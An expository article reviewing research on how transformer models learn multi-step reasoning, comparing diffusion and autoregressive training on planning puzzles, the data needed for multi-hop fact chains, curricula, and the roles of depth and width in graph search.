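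What matters for the fork is the variety of contexts. The correct route in the worked puzzle was 8,2 / 2,0 / 0,11 / 11,5 / 5,3. Suppose that the mask covers the first 0, the token at the fork. How hard it is to restore depends on which later tokens happen to be visible:

| Visible after the fork | What restores the 0 |
|---|---|
| The 0 that begins the next edge | Copying it |
| An 11, but not that 0 | One lookup: the edge that ends in 11 |
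| A 5, but no 0 or 11 | Two lookups |
| Only the goal, or nothing | Three lookups, as in the autoregressive model |

Five of the later tokens can help the model choose correctly at the fork. If the training program picks the share of tokens to hide uniformly between none and all, at least one of the five is visible in about 71% of the cases where the fork is hidden. The model therefore practises the same choice at every level of difficulty, using only the original puzzles. An autoregressive model is trained only on the case in the bottom row, where none of the five is visible.

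Ye and colleagues found that the diffusion model's loss on a fork at distance 3 was much lower than the autoregressive model's, even when they hid every later token so that both models had the same information. Training on easier versions of the prediction, with some later tokens visible, seems to have helped the diffusion model with the hard one.

With 3 layers, 6 million parameters and the same 50,000 puzzles, the diffusion model solved the puzzles perfectly at every distance. At that size, it also solved every Sudoku puzzle in the test set. On Countdown with four numbers, it scored 52.0% with 6 million parameters, ahead of LLaMA 13B, and 91.5% with 85 million. With five numbers, it scored 27.0% and 46.6% at those two sizes.

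These scores come from a version that gives extra weight to hard tokens, using the same formula that had failed to help the autoregressive model. Without this reweighting, the 85-million-parameter model still solved 87.3% of the four-number problems, so the reweighting is not the main reason for the gap.

Ye and colleagues also tested the models trained on four-number problems on the Game of 24, where the target is always 24. The diffusion model solved 76.0% and the autoregressive model 18.8%. GPT-4, a far larger pretrained model from 2023, solved 4% to 9% with ordinary prompts and 74% when an external program searched through its suggestions.

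The diffusion models trained for longer, making 1,200 passes through the path puzzles and 600 through the Countdown problems, compared with 200 and 40 for the autoregressive models. Ye and colleagues say that they trained the autoregressive models to convergence, and their curves show accuracy rising quickly and then levelling off. Training time is therefore less likely to explain the gap, but accuracy can still jump after a plateau.

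Increasing model size did not reliably help the diffusion model either. At 303 million parameters, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.3% on problems with four numbers and from 46.6% to 39.0% on problems with five. The autoregressive model also got worse between those two sizes, so its drop is not evidence of a problem specific to predicting one token at a time. Both models improved when trained on a million problems, the diffusion model to 95.6%, so it is more likely that 500,000 problems were too few for a model of that size under either objective.

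### Starting from the end

A diffusion model's advantage may come only partly from seeing many contexts in training, because it can also choose which token to write first. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied this on path-star graphs in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. In these graphs, several arms of equal length leave one centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint.

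A trained diffusion model filled in the path backwards, starting from the goal. In that direction there is only one edge to follow at each step, so each token takes one lookup. By the time the model reaches the fork, it has already written the node after the fork.

To test whether this was the cause, Trainin and colleagues changed the task in three ways and counted how many examples each kind of model needed:

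- When both models wrote the path in reverse, the autoregressive model learned as quickly as the diffusion model.
- When both received the correct choice at the fork as a hint, they again needed similar amounts of data.
- When both had to output only the node at the fork, the diffusion model lost its advantage. It had no other tokens to fill in first, and needed about as many examples as the autoregressive model.

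This is good evidence that the diffusion model mostly avoids the lookahead instead of doing it better. The same strategy would work on the puzzles of Ye and colleagues, even though they designed them so that reversing the output would not help. A model that can write in any order can work forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two parts meet at the crossing, without ever having to choose between branches. Trainin and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a graph with forks next to both ends and a given middle node, where the model started from the middle and worked outwards.

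The model relied on this order and became less accurate when forced to write more than two tokens at once. On a graph with two arms of length 20, average accuracy per token was above 99% with one or two tokens per round, 76% with four and 36% with eight. The model had learned some longer jumps, but not reliably.

Countdown fits this account less well. Ye and colleagues ran their 85-million-parameter diffusion model with a single round, so it had to write the entire answer at once and could not fill in some parts before others. It still solved 75% of the four-number problems, against 45.8% for the autoregressive model. On that task, training on partly hidden answers seems to have taught the network something it could use in one pass.

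The results of Trainin and colleagues also qualify the earlier failures of autoregressive models. Their autoregressive models had 12 layers and 21.5 million parameters and trained on up to 50 million puzzles without repeating any. They learned the task almost perfectly on most of the graphs when the loss covered both the path and the text describing the graph. When the loss covered only the path, they did not converge within the same training budget. Accuracy typically rose once, stayed flat for a long time and then rose again, so a run that ended during the flat stretch would have looked finished. Larger autoregressive models reached the second rise earlier, but still needed far more examples than diffusion models.

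### Diffusion can fail too

A masked diffusion model trains on every pattern of gaps. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), some of these gap-filling problems are computationally hard for certain kinds of data, if a conjecture from statistical physics holds, while an autoregressive model that predicts the tokens in the right order faces only easy ones.

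In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), autoregressive models stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is chance, on path-star graphs with five arms. Of eight diffusion runs that differed only in their random seeds, some solved the task and others stalled. In one example of a failed run, the model filled in the path from the start, as an autoregressive model would, and chose the wrong arm.

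Wang and colleagues also built a hybrid that could choose which block of tokens to write next but had to write each block from left to right. It did about as badly as the autoregressive model, but it solved the task perfectly when each block was a single token, which removed the left-to-right restriction. This supports the view that the order of writing is decisive on these graphs. On another task, estimating a linear function from examples, the autoregressive model succeeded, while the standard diffusion model became unstable as the number of dimensions grew.

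### The order of writing in Sudoku

Order can matter more than size in Sudoku as well. Wang and colleagues trained two autoregressive models from scratch, one built like LLaMA and one like Qwen, to fill in the grid from left to right, and neither solved any puzzles. In *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an autoregressive model with 42 million parameters solved 9.7% of the puzzles in the ordinary order and 87.2% with a learned order for filling the cells. Even with the learned order, it solved only 32.6% of a harder set. The studies use different puzzles, so their scores are comparable only within each study, but the 77.5-point gain at a fixed size is far larger than any gain Ye and colleagues got by adding parameters to an autoregressive model.

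Diffusion models depend on order in the same way. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) took one kind of trained model and changed only how it chose the next cell to fill. It solved 12.1% of the puzzles when it chose cells at random and 80.2% when it always chose the cell it was most confident about.

He and colleagues also found that diffusion models have an advantage that doesn't depend on the order in which they write tokens. A diffusion model predicts all the hidden tokens together, including those it will not write yet, and its internal vectors for those tokens can feed into its prediction of the token it writes next. When the researchers prevented the hidden positions from exchanging information, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns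 what.

A left-to-right model then got the same kind of practice. It still wrote one token at a time, but during training it had to predict all the remaining tokens at each point, and it could use its internal vectors for them. Its Sudoku accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary autoregressive model. On Countdown with five numbers the gain was small, from 2.6% to 8.6%.

The gain came from training the model to predict further ahead, not from extra computation alone. When He and colleagues kept the additional positions on larger Sudoku grids but trained the model only on the next token, results got worse as they added more positions.

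### Full-size models

It's harder to tell whether these advantages carry over to general language models. Trainin and colleagues compared two diffusion language models with three autoregressive ones, giving each a few examples in the prompt and no further training. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku. Results were mixed on planning trips between cities. The larger diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, did much worse than the others on that task, largely because its answers were not in the required format.

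These models differ in size, training data and later tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training objective. Dream 7B, the smaller diffusion model, comes closest to a controlled case. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* notes that Dream's developers started from the weights of an autoregressive model of the same size and reported similar results on standard tests but clear gains on Sudoku and Countdown. But changing the objective also involved additional training, which may account for some of the gains.

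## How much data does a hard step need, and which data?

On the path puzzle, Ye and colleagues' small network needed exponentially more examples as the planning distance grew. The data requirement is clearer for questions about chains of facts, because one can count every possible question and work out what share a model has to be trained on.

### Chains of two, three and four facts

Yao and colleagues generated profiles of fictional people, with sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" chain these relations together, and the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

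The larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller has 250 people and 10 relations. The people form five equal tiers. Each relation leads from one tier to the next, and every question starts in the bottom tier. The larger dataset therefore has 100 starting people and 20 choices of relation at each hop. This gives 100 × 20² = 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions.

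Yao and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers, from scratch on all the profiles and a random sample of questions of one length. They then tested it on other questions of the same length. The model had seen every fact it needed, but not in that combination. Taking the two-hop sample as their unit, they increased the sample for longer chains in steps until accuracy passed 80%:

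| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Sample that sufficed | Share of possible | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | not tested |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% (100,000) |
| Larger | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% (1 million) |
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% | 99.8% | not tested |
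| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% | 99.9% | 12.6% (8,000) |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% | 96.4% | 9.2% (40,000) |

On the larger dataset, three-hop questions needed 10 times as much data as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions needed 100 times as much. On the smaller dataset, the factors were 5 and 20. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which fits the results, but three chain lengths are few to fit a curve to. The factors are also rough, because nobody checked whether fewer two-hop questions would have been enough, and the sample sizes tested were far apart. On the larger dataset, four hops could have needed anywhere from 5 to 20 times as much data as three.

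The share of possible questions used in training fell with each hop, so the models learned something general. The model trained on 2 million four-hop questions correctly answered every question in a test sample from the other 14 million.

The number of different questions mattered, not the amount of training. For each chain length and dataset, all models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller sample saw the same questions more often. Models with larger samples also learned sooner. A model with 400,000 three-hop questions reached 100% by step 5,000, when a model with 200,000 was still at 10%.

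Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not reduce the number of samples needed, and neither did training larger versions of GPT-2 from scratch on the smaller dataset.

### Lookups or combinations?

A fourth hop adds another lookup and multiplies the number of possible questions by the number of relations. To find out which of these increases the amount of data needed, Yao and colleagues kept the four hops and restricted the relations that could appear in the first two. With only one possible relation in each of those positions, the basic sample of 20,000 questions was enough. The amount needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the number of combinations, rather than the number of facts in each chain, is the main reason more data is needed.

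This test has a weakness, because the restriction may have shortened the chain as well as reducing the combinations. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same person two hops up. The model could memorise those 100 pairs, which would make a four-hop question little more than a two-hop one.

### When can a model swap one input for another?

There is a mathematical reason to expect combinations to be expensive. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, study a two-hop task with three input tokens. One table turns the first two tokens into an intermediate result, and a second table turns that result and the third token into the answer:

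t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Both tables are random, so a model has no regularity to use except the two-step structure itself. It never sees the intermediate result.

Suppose the pairs (3, 8) and (5, 1) have the same intermediate result, and the training data include both 3, 8, 2 → 9 and 5, 1, 2 → 9. Both pairs give the same answer when followed by 2, which is some evidence that they are interchangeable. If the data also include 3, 8, 7 → 4, the model can infer 5, 1, 7 → 4 without having seen it.

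Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same answer in all of them. (Here *k* counts shared contexts, not hops.) A dataset's coverage is the set of inputs reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments, once or repeatedly. A model that relies only on such swaps has no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

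With 50 tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to bring every test question within coverage at *k* = 1, so an ideal learner that accepted a single shared context as proof would need no more. GPT-2 needed about 20,000, roughly a third of the approximately 61,000 combinations available for training. In a run with 10,000 examples, it learned questions backed by many shared contexts much sooner than those backed by few. Its accuracy on questions outside the coverage stayed at chance, one in 50, throughout 50,000 passes through the data.

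To see how the need for data grows with the number of tokens, *n*, suppose the training data includes each of the *n*³ possible inputs with probability *p*. The number of examples is then N = *n*³*p*.

1. About *n* different pairs lead to each intermediate result, since there are *n*² pairs and *n* results.
2. For two of these pairs, the training data include both with a given third token with probability *p*². There are *n* possible third tokens, so the pairs share about *np*² contexts on average.
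3. When that number is small, the probability that they share at least *k* contexts is roughly (*np*²)^*k*, leaving out constants.
4. The model needs a chain of swaps between any two of the *n* pairs. Links between random points join them all into one network once each link has a probability of about 1/*n*, ignoring logarithms.
5. Setting (*np*²)^*k* equal to 1/*n* gives *p* = *n*^(−1/2 − 1/(2*k*)).

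Multiplying by *n*³ gives the result in the theorem:

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough and 2.25 if the model needs two, and it approaches 2.5 as the model needs more. Chang and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice when *n* is large and that, for *k* of at least 2, some two-hop tasks need that many. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the data needed by between 4 and 5.7, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. As with the chains of facts, the model has to see more examples as the number of tokens grows, though they make up a smaller share of the possible inputs.

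To test this, they trained GPT-2 models from scratch on token sets of 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest dataset that gave 99% accuracy. The exponents they measured were:

| Task | 68 million parameters | 96 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Three hops | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

The two-hop exponents lie in the predicted range, and a model with about 20 times as many parameters did not have a lower exponent. But the measurements are not very precise. Each dataset threshold could be up to 25% too high, which alone could shift an exponent by about 0.2 over a fourfold range of token set sizes. On a third task, with four input tokens, the exponent fell from 2.47 for the smallest model to 2.17 for the largest, which may be noise or a small benefit of size. An exponent also describes only how fast the need for data grows with token set size, so a larger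 model with the same exponent could still need, say, half as many examples at every size.

Real questions also have regularities that random tables lack. For example, a model may be able to use the same fact in either position of a two-hop question, or make use of a + b being equal to b + a. Chang and colleagues deliberately leave out such regularities, so their theorem applies to models that generalise only by swapping fragments.

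### What written steps change

Chang and colleagues also trained models to write the intermediate results before the answer. The exponent for three hops fell from about 2.6 to 1.76, and the exponents for two, three and five hops became nearly equal. Since each written step is a single lookup, the model no longer needs to see so many more combinations as the chain gets longer.

One kind of task remained hard, in which the model needs the second token both to find the intermediate result and to get from that result to the answer. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share the second token, so much less of what the model learns from one pair applies to others. Even after ordinary training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available combinations, GPT-2 did not fully learn the rest, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000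 passes through the data, a model reached 96% accuracy, but it had formed a separate internal representation of each intermediate result for each value of the second token. Writing out the intermediate result raised accuracy but did not make it perfect.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why language models struggle with planning, where one fact about the current state often affects several later steps. They have not tested this explanation directly.

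### Easier questions first

Easier questions can also reduce the amount of data needed, even when the model must answer at once. Yao and colleagues added 32,000 two-hop questions and 100,000 three-hop questions to the four-hop training set of their larger dataset. One group of models trained on everything mixed together. Another followed a curriculum: first two-hop questions alone, then two- and three-hop questions, and finally all three kinds. Both groups had the same questions and the same total number of training steps, so the only difference was the order. Accuracy on new four-hop questions, in percent, was:

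| Four-hop questions in training | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hop questions only | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 100 |
| Mixed with easier questions | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 100 |
| Easier questions first | 9.4 | 36.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle column, the questions were identical, but one order gave 3.7% and the other 100%. The curriculum cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000, or 0.6% of all possible ones. Including the easier questions, the total was 232,000. The sample needed still grew with the number of hops, with three hops taking twice the two-hop sample and four hops taking five times the two-hop sample.

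Simple mixing helped more on the smaller dataset, where it halved the number of four-hop questions needed, from 80,000 to 40,000. With 20,000 four-hop questions, its average accuracy was 71%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 41 points, about what two successful runs and one failed run would produce.

To see why the order matters, Yao and colleagues replaced the internal vectors in single layers during training and measured how much the answers depended on them. In a model trained only on four-hop questions, the layers that find the first, second and third intermediate person all became important at about the same time, around step 17,000. Under the curriculum, they became important one after another, each building on the layers already in place. A network that must assemble the whole chain at once probably gains little from getting only one part right, much like a network learning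 parity.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a similar gap for algorithms that learn from averages over the training data, as gradient descent roughly does. If such an algorithm has a realistic amount of compute and trains only on the final answers to long chains, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with chain length. If it can train on chains of one, two, four and eight hops and so on, a polynomial number is enough.

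A curriculum can also speed up learning when models write out their steps. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the number of training steps needed grew as a power of the problem's depth, and the exponent was smaller with a curriculum than with a uniform mix of depths or with hard problems alone. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that simple examples are necessary in reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. That makes sense, since a model gets no reward from problems it never solves.

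### Random graphs and balanced graphs

In these experiments, the researchers chose how many hard questions the model would see, but a dataset that nobody designed may contain hardly any. The graph-search experiments in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* show how much the number of hard questions matters.

The task resembles the fork in the path puzzle, but the model outputs only the next node, not the rest of the route. Saparov and colleagues used a very small transformer, with 6 layers and a width of 16. Unlike an autoregressive model, it let each input token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. They generated new graphs throughout training, 883 million in all, so the model could not memorise a fixed set.

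They trained one model on each of three kinds of graph:

- For random graphs, a program gave each node between one and four parents, chosen at random from the nodes before it.
- Star graphs were path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- For balanced graphs, the program first picked the lookahead, with every value up to 20 equally likely. It then laid a path of that length and added competing branches at least as long. Finally it added a chain leading into the start and some randomly connected nodes, so that the model could not pick out the right branch by a simple cue.

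The model trained on random graphs did badly on deeper searches (larger lookaheads), even at depths that occurred in its training data, such as 5. In a sample of 10 million random graphs with 41 nodes, lookaheads above 6 were practically absent. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. All three models used the same network, so it was big enough for the task, but 883 million examples of the wrong kind had not taught it to search.

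Adding random examples therefore adds few hard ones. Suppose graphs become ten times rarer with each additional step of lookahead they require. Ten times as many random graphs would then give the model enough practice at only one more step, and it could already solve nearly all of the extra graphs. Choosing each graph's depth before generating it gives every depth the same number of examples without increasing the total.

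Balanced graphs contain more deep searches and also fewer cues that a model could use as a shortcut, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The star graphs help a little. They contain many long branches but have a very regular shape, and the model trained on them did not fully learn to search other graphs, so depth alone was probably not enough.

Training at the right depths also had limits. A model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing deeper. These graphs were also limited in size. Saparov and colleagues found that training failed more often as the graphs grew, and making the model bigger did not solve this.

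Rarity also can't explain the results on chains of facts. Every question in the four-hop training set of Yao and colleagues had four hops, and the model still needed 2 million of them unless it was trained on shorter chains first. A better mix of data removes the wait for rare cases, but the model still has to learn from many different combinations.

### Rare combinations in ordinary data

Ordinary text and images are closer to the random graphs than to the balanced ones. Chang and colleagues point out that a combination can be rare even when its parts are common. The parts then share few contexts with anything else, so in practice a model may handle the combination as if it were outside the coverage.

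Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. They found that most pairs never do, and plausible phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent. The number of possible pairs grows with the product of the two vocabulary sizes, and the number of longer combinations grows faster still, so a bigger dataset of the same kind will always leave out most combinations.

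Uselis and colleagues then tested the effects of more data and more varied data separately. They trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and tested them on pairs that had never occurred together in training. Adding more images of the same pairs did not help, but adding more colours, more shapes and more combinations of them did. They also proved that two combinations per property value are enough if the network represents an image as the sum of one vector for each property.

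These models are image classifiers, and naming two properties doesn't require a chain of dependent steps, so one shouldn't expect two examples per fact to be enough for a four-hop question. But the finding that variety matters more than volume agrees with the results on chains of facts, where training longer on the same questions helped little.

Some experiments on language models show the same pattern. *CompoWorld* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model to carry out tasks with software tools. One version trained on 1,000 recorded attempts in single environments, and the other on 1,000 in environments that each combined several. On a test of automated office work [AutomationBench], the single-environment version scored 12.8 and the combined-environment version scored 33.3. On a banking test, the scores were 9.6 and 17.5. Training on single environments made the model slightly worse on two of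 the tests than it was before fine-tuning. The attempts in combined environments were probably also longer and harder, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

More data of the same kind can also help. *-CFQ* (2020) tested how well models translate questions into database queries when the questions combine familiar parts in new ways. Accuracy kept improving as the training set grew, but the new combinations remained difficult at every size tried.

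A pretrained model may need far fewer examples of the hard case. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had to combine two operations such as cropping and scaling. It solved none of the test tasks when its fine-tuning data contained no two-step examples, and 33.6% when the data contained 250. This measure is generous because a task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The gains were also uneven, as the model solved about two-thirds of the tasks with some operations in the outer position and none of the tasks with others, including cropping. Still, accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and the solved tasks covered 139 different pairs of operations.

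*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports a similar effect on general reasoning tests. When the fine-tuning data covered a broader range of solution methods, models used rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

### The same facts in another position

Sometimes a model has enough examples, but a fact never appears in the position where the model needs it. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an 8-layer model from scratch on single facts and two-hop questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. The model learned those facts individually, but its accuracy at combining them stayed near zero. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit for facts about people who never appeared in such combinations.

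The likely cause is that these models look up successive facts in successive layers, so a fact learned only for the first lookup may not be available for the second. Venuto and Venuto therefore repeated all the single facts with a placeholder token, which moved each fact into the position it would have as the second hop of a question, without adding any two-hop questions. After long training, the model also combined the withheld facts correctly.

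The method failed when only the withheld facts appeared in the new format, and also when the training data contained no two-hop questions. So the model still needed examples to learn how to combine facts, but it did not need an example for every fact.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes an even smaller change, adding items that map each intermediate person to themselves. This was enough for models to answer new two-hop combinations correctly, but the paper attributes the success mostly to a shortcut directly from the first person to the answer. The change did not work when Venuto and Venuto tried it on their more complex task without two-hop questions.

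### Uneven data can help

Models can learn better when some skills are more common than others in the training data. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 − 4, treating each operation and its number, such as "× 3" or "+ 1", as a separate skill. They found that models did better when a few skills were common and most were rare than when all were equally common, even though the test used them equally often. They also proved that, for a simplified task, uneven data reduces the number of examples needed.

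A plausible reason is that problems made up entirely of common operations occur often enough for the model to learn them first. It can then already chain operations when it trains on the rare ones, so the uneven data works like a curriculum even though nobody ordered it. This doesn't contradict the graph results, because in random graphs the deep search itself is rare, rather than a single operation, and the common graphs give the model no practice at it.

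## Do more parameters help, and does it matter where they go?

Extra parameters can add depth or width to a transformer, and either way they give it more weights to store facts in. A task may need only one of the three. The 303-million-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on the path puzzle was both deeper and wider than their smallest one, but it still did not solve the puzzle at every distance.

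### Larger graphs and larger models

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* includes two experiments on model size. Both generated new balanced graphs throughout training, so the models had a steady supply of new examples, including plenty that required deep searches.

In the first experiment, Saparov and colleagues kept the model at 8 layers and a width of 16 while increasing the maximum size of the graphs. They trained the model from 14 random seeds at each size, and the share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data within 236 million examples fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Eight layers were probably enough, at least for graphs of up to 41 nodes, because a 6-layer model of the same width learned to search those when it trained on 883 million examples.

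The second experiment fixed the maximum at 31 nodes and used models of widely varying sizes, with four seeds for each. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a plateau at a loss of about 1, which is roughly the loss from guessing evenly among three nodes. But a model's size had no clear relation to the number of examples it needed to get past the plateau and solve the task. A repeat with ordinary autoregressive transformers, using two seeds per setting, gave much the same result.

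Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale will not produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the models were tiny and differed mainly in width, and results varied so much between seeds that four runs could easily miss a moderate benefit. Small models could also already learn graphs of 31 nodes, so the experiment tested whether larger models learn faster, not whether they can learn graphs that smaller ones can't. The experiment does suggest that neither depth nor width was the limit at this graph size, because small networks could carry out the search and wider ones didn't learn it faster.

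### Doubling the reach at every layer

Saparov and colleagues studied how the successful models search by looking at attention, the part of a layer that copies information between positions. They altered attention weights one at a time and used the effects on the answer to work out which copying steps mattered.

In the algorithm they found, each node's vector holds a set of other nodes, for example those from which a path leads to it. In each layer, the node copies the set of another node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. Take a chain that runs from node 0, the start, through nodes 1, 2, 3 and so on to node 8, the goal. Every node merges sets at the same time, but it is enough to follow the goal:

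| Layer | Node 8 copies from | That node's set so far | Node 8's set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 7 | Empty | 7 |
| 2 | Node 7 | 6 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | Node 6 | 4, 5 | 4 to 7 |
| 4 | Node 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 7 |

After four layers, the goal's set includes the start and everything in between, so the model can identify which neighbour of the start leads to the goal. The copying distances of 1, 1, 2 and 4 are the main ones Saparov and colleagues observed in the first four layers of one trained model. Following one edge per layer would take eight layers. With doubling, a 16-step chain needs only one more layer than an 8-step chain, and a 1,024-step chain needs 11 layers in all.

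The algorithm explained the trained models' behavior on almost all the test graphs, but not an untrained model's. The models didn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because they had more layers than they needed. This may be why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could not search much further.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that doubling can solve graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. Let Bₘ(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2^m steps leads from i to j. Then Bₘ₊₁(i, j) holds if there is some node k for which Bₘ(i, k) and Bₘ(k, j) both hold. Each round of this takes two layers, and preparing the input and reading off the answer take 18 more, so for a graph of *n* nodes

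layers needed = 18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2 billion. These numbers are not predictions for real language models, because the construction uses n³ blank tokens as working space (about 2 million for 128 nodes) and parts of it read later tokens, which an autoregressive model can't do. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) also proves that logarithmic depth is enough if the width grows as a small power of the graph's size.

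These are proofs that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also covers training. A simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, and it learns the correct algorithm only if most of its training graphs are within that limit. Adding many graphs beyond the limit could therefore make a shallow network learn less well.

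### Facts in the weights

The chains of facts that Yao and colleagues studied seem to need about one more layer for each hop. On their smaller dataset, they trained shallower versions of GPT-2 with the amount of data that had been enough for 12 layers. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
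| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Models needed three layers to reach 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five layers on four hops. These runs were preliminary, and more data might have let the shallower models reach 90% too.

The difference from graph search probably comes from where the facts are stored. When the input lists the edges, each edge has its own position, so a model can join edges all over the graph at once, before identifying which ones matter. If the facts are in the weights instead, a model asked for the teacher of A's father can't retrieve the teacher until it has identified the father.

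A model could avoid some of these lookups by storing combinations such as "teacher of the father", but that requires storing more entries. In the larger dataset, four-hop questions draw on 8,000 single facts. A model that stored every combination of the first two hops and every combination of the last two could answer in two lookups, but it would need 80,000 entries.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. Consider a model with L layers, H attention heads per layer (units that each copy information between positions) and vectors of *d* numbers with *p* bits each. The bound assumes that which tokens the heads attend to does not depend on the person in the question. The argument then goes like this:

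1. The question names the relations first and the person afterwards, so what the model computes at the relation tokens cannot depend on the person.
2. The last four tokens get their information about the relations through attention, which can carry at most 4LHpd bits to them.
3. For some sets of relations, *k* hops can produce at least (3/2)^k different mappings from people to people. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits.
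4. Therefore 4LHpd must be at least k/2, which gives L ≥ k / (8pdH).

For a fixed width, the bound on depth grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the constant is far too small to explain the experiments. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer (H) and a width of 768 (d), so at 16 bits per number (p), 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The theorem would therefore rule out a single layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that four hops need about five layers comes from the experiments.

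Adding layers beyond that helped little. GPT-2 small, medium and large have 12, 24 and 36 layers, but they scored 9.2%, 10.2% and 11.0% when trained on 40,000 four-hop questions, half the number that was enough. On this task, depth limited only the shallowest models, and the rest were limited by data.

### Can width stand in for depth?

Merrill and Sabharwal compared depth and width directly, on a task in which the model reads a series of reshufflings of five objects and reports their combined effect after each one. One set of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. Another had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each depth and width, they took the best run and found the longest series, of *n* reshufflings, on which it was at least 95% accurate. With *d* for the number of layers and *w* for the width, the results closely followed two formulas:

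d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7

Adding about five layers doubled the length that a model could handle, whereas doubling the width added only seven reshufflings. With 6 layers and a width of 512, both formulas give a length of about 23 reshufflings. Reaching 46 would take about five more layers, or 1.8 times as many parameters. Widening the model instead would take a width of nearly 5,000 and more than 80 times as many parameters, if the trend held that far beyond the widths tested.

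Width can help more when the task has a simpler structure. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports results for widths from 32 to 1,024 on graphs with 100 nodes. On grids, accuracy on new examples approached 100% as width increased. On graphs made up of separate chains, the models also fitted their training data almost perfectly, but extra width raised the test loss and did not improve test accuracy. This may be because a wide model can give each node of a grid something like coordinates and compare those instead of following a path, a shortcut that separate chains don't offer.

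### More depth from the same parameters

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding each pass's output into the next, so it gets deeper without gaining parameters. Looping also suits the doubling method, which repeats one operation. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a single layer, run ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times, can follow a chain of *p* references through the prompt, so eight references take five passes.

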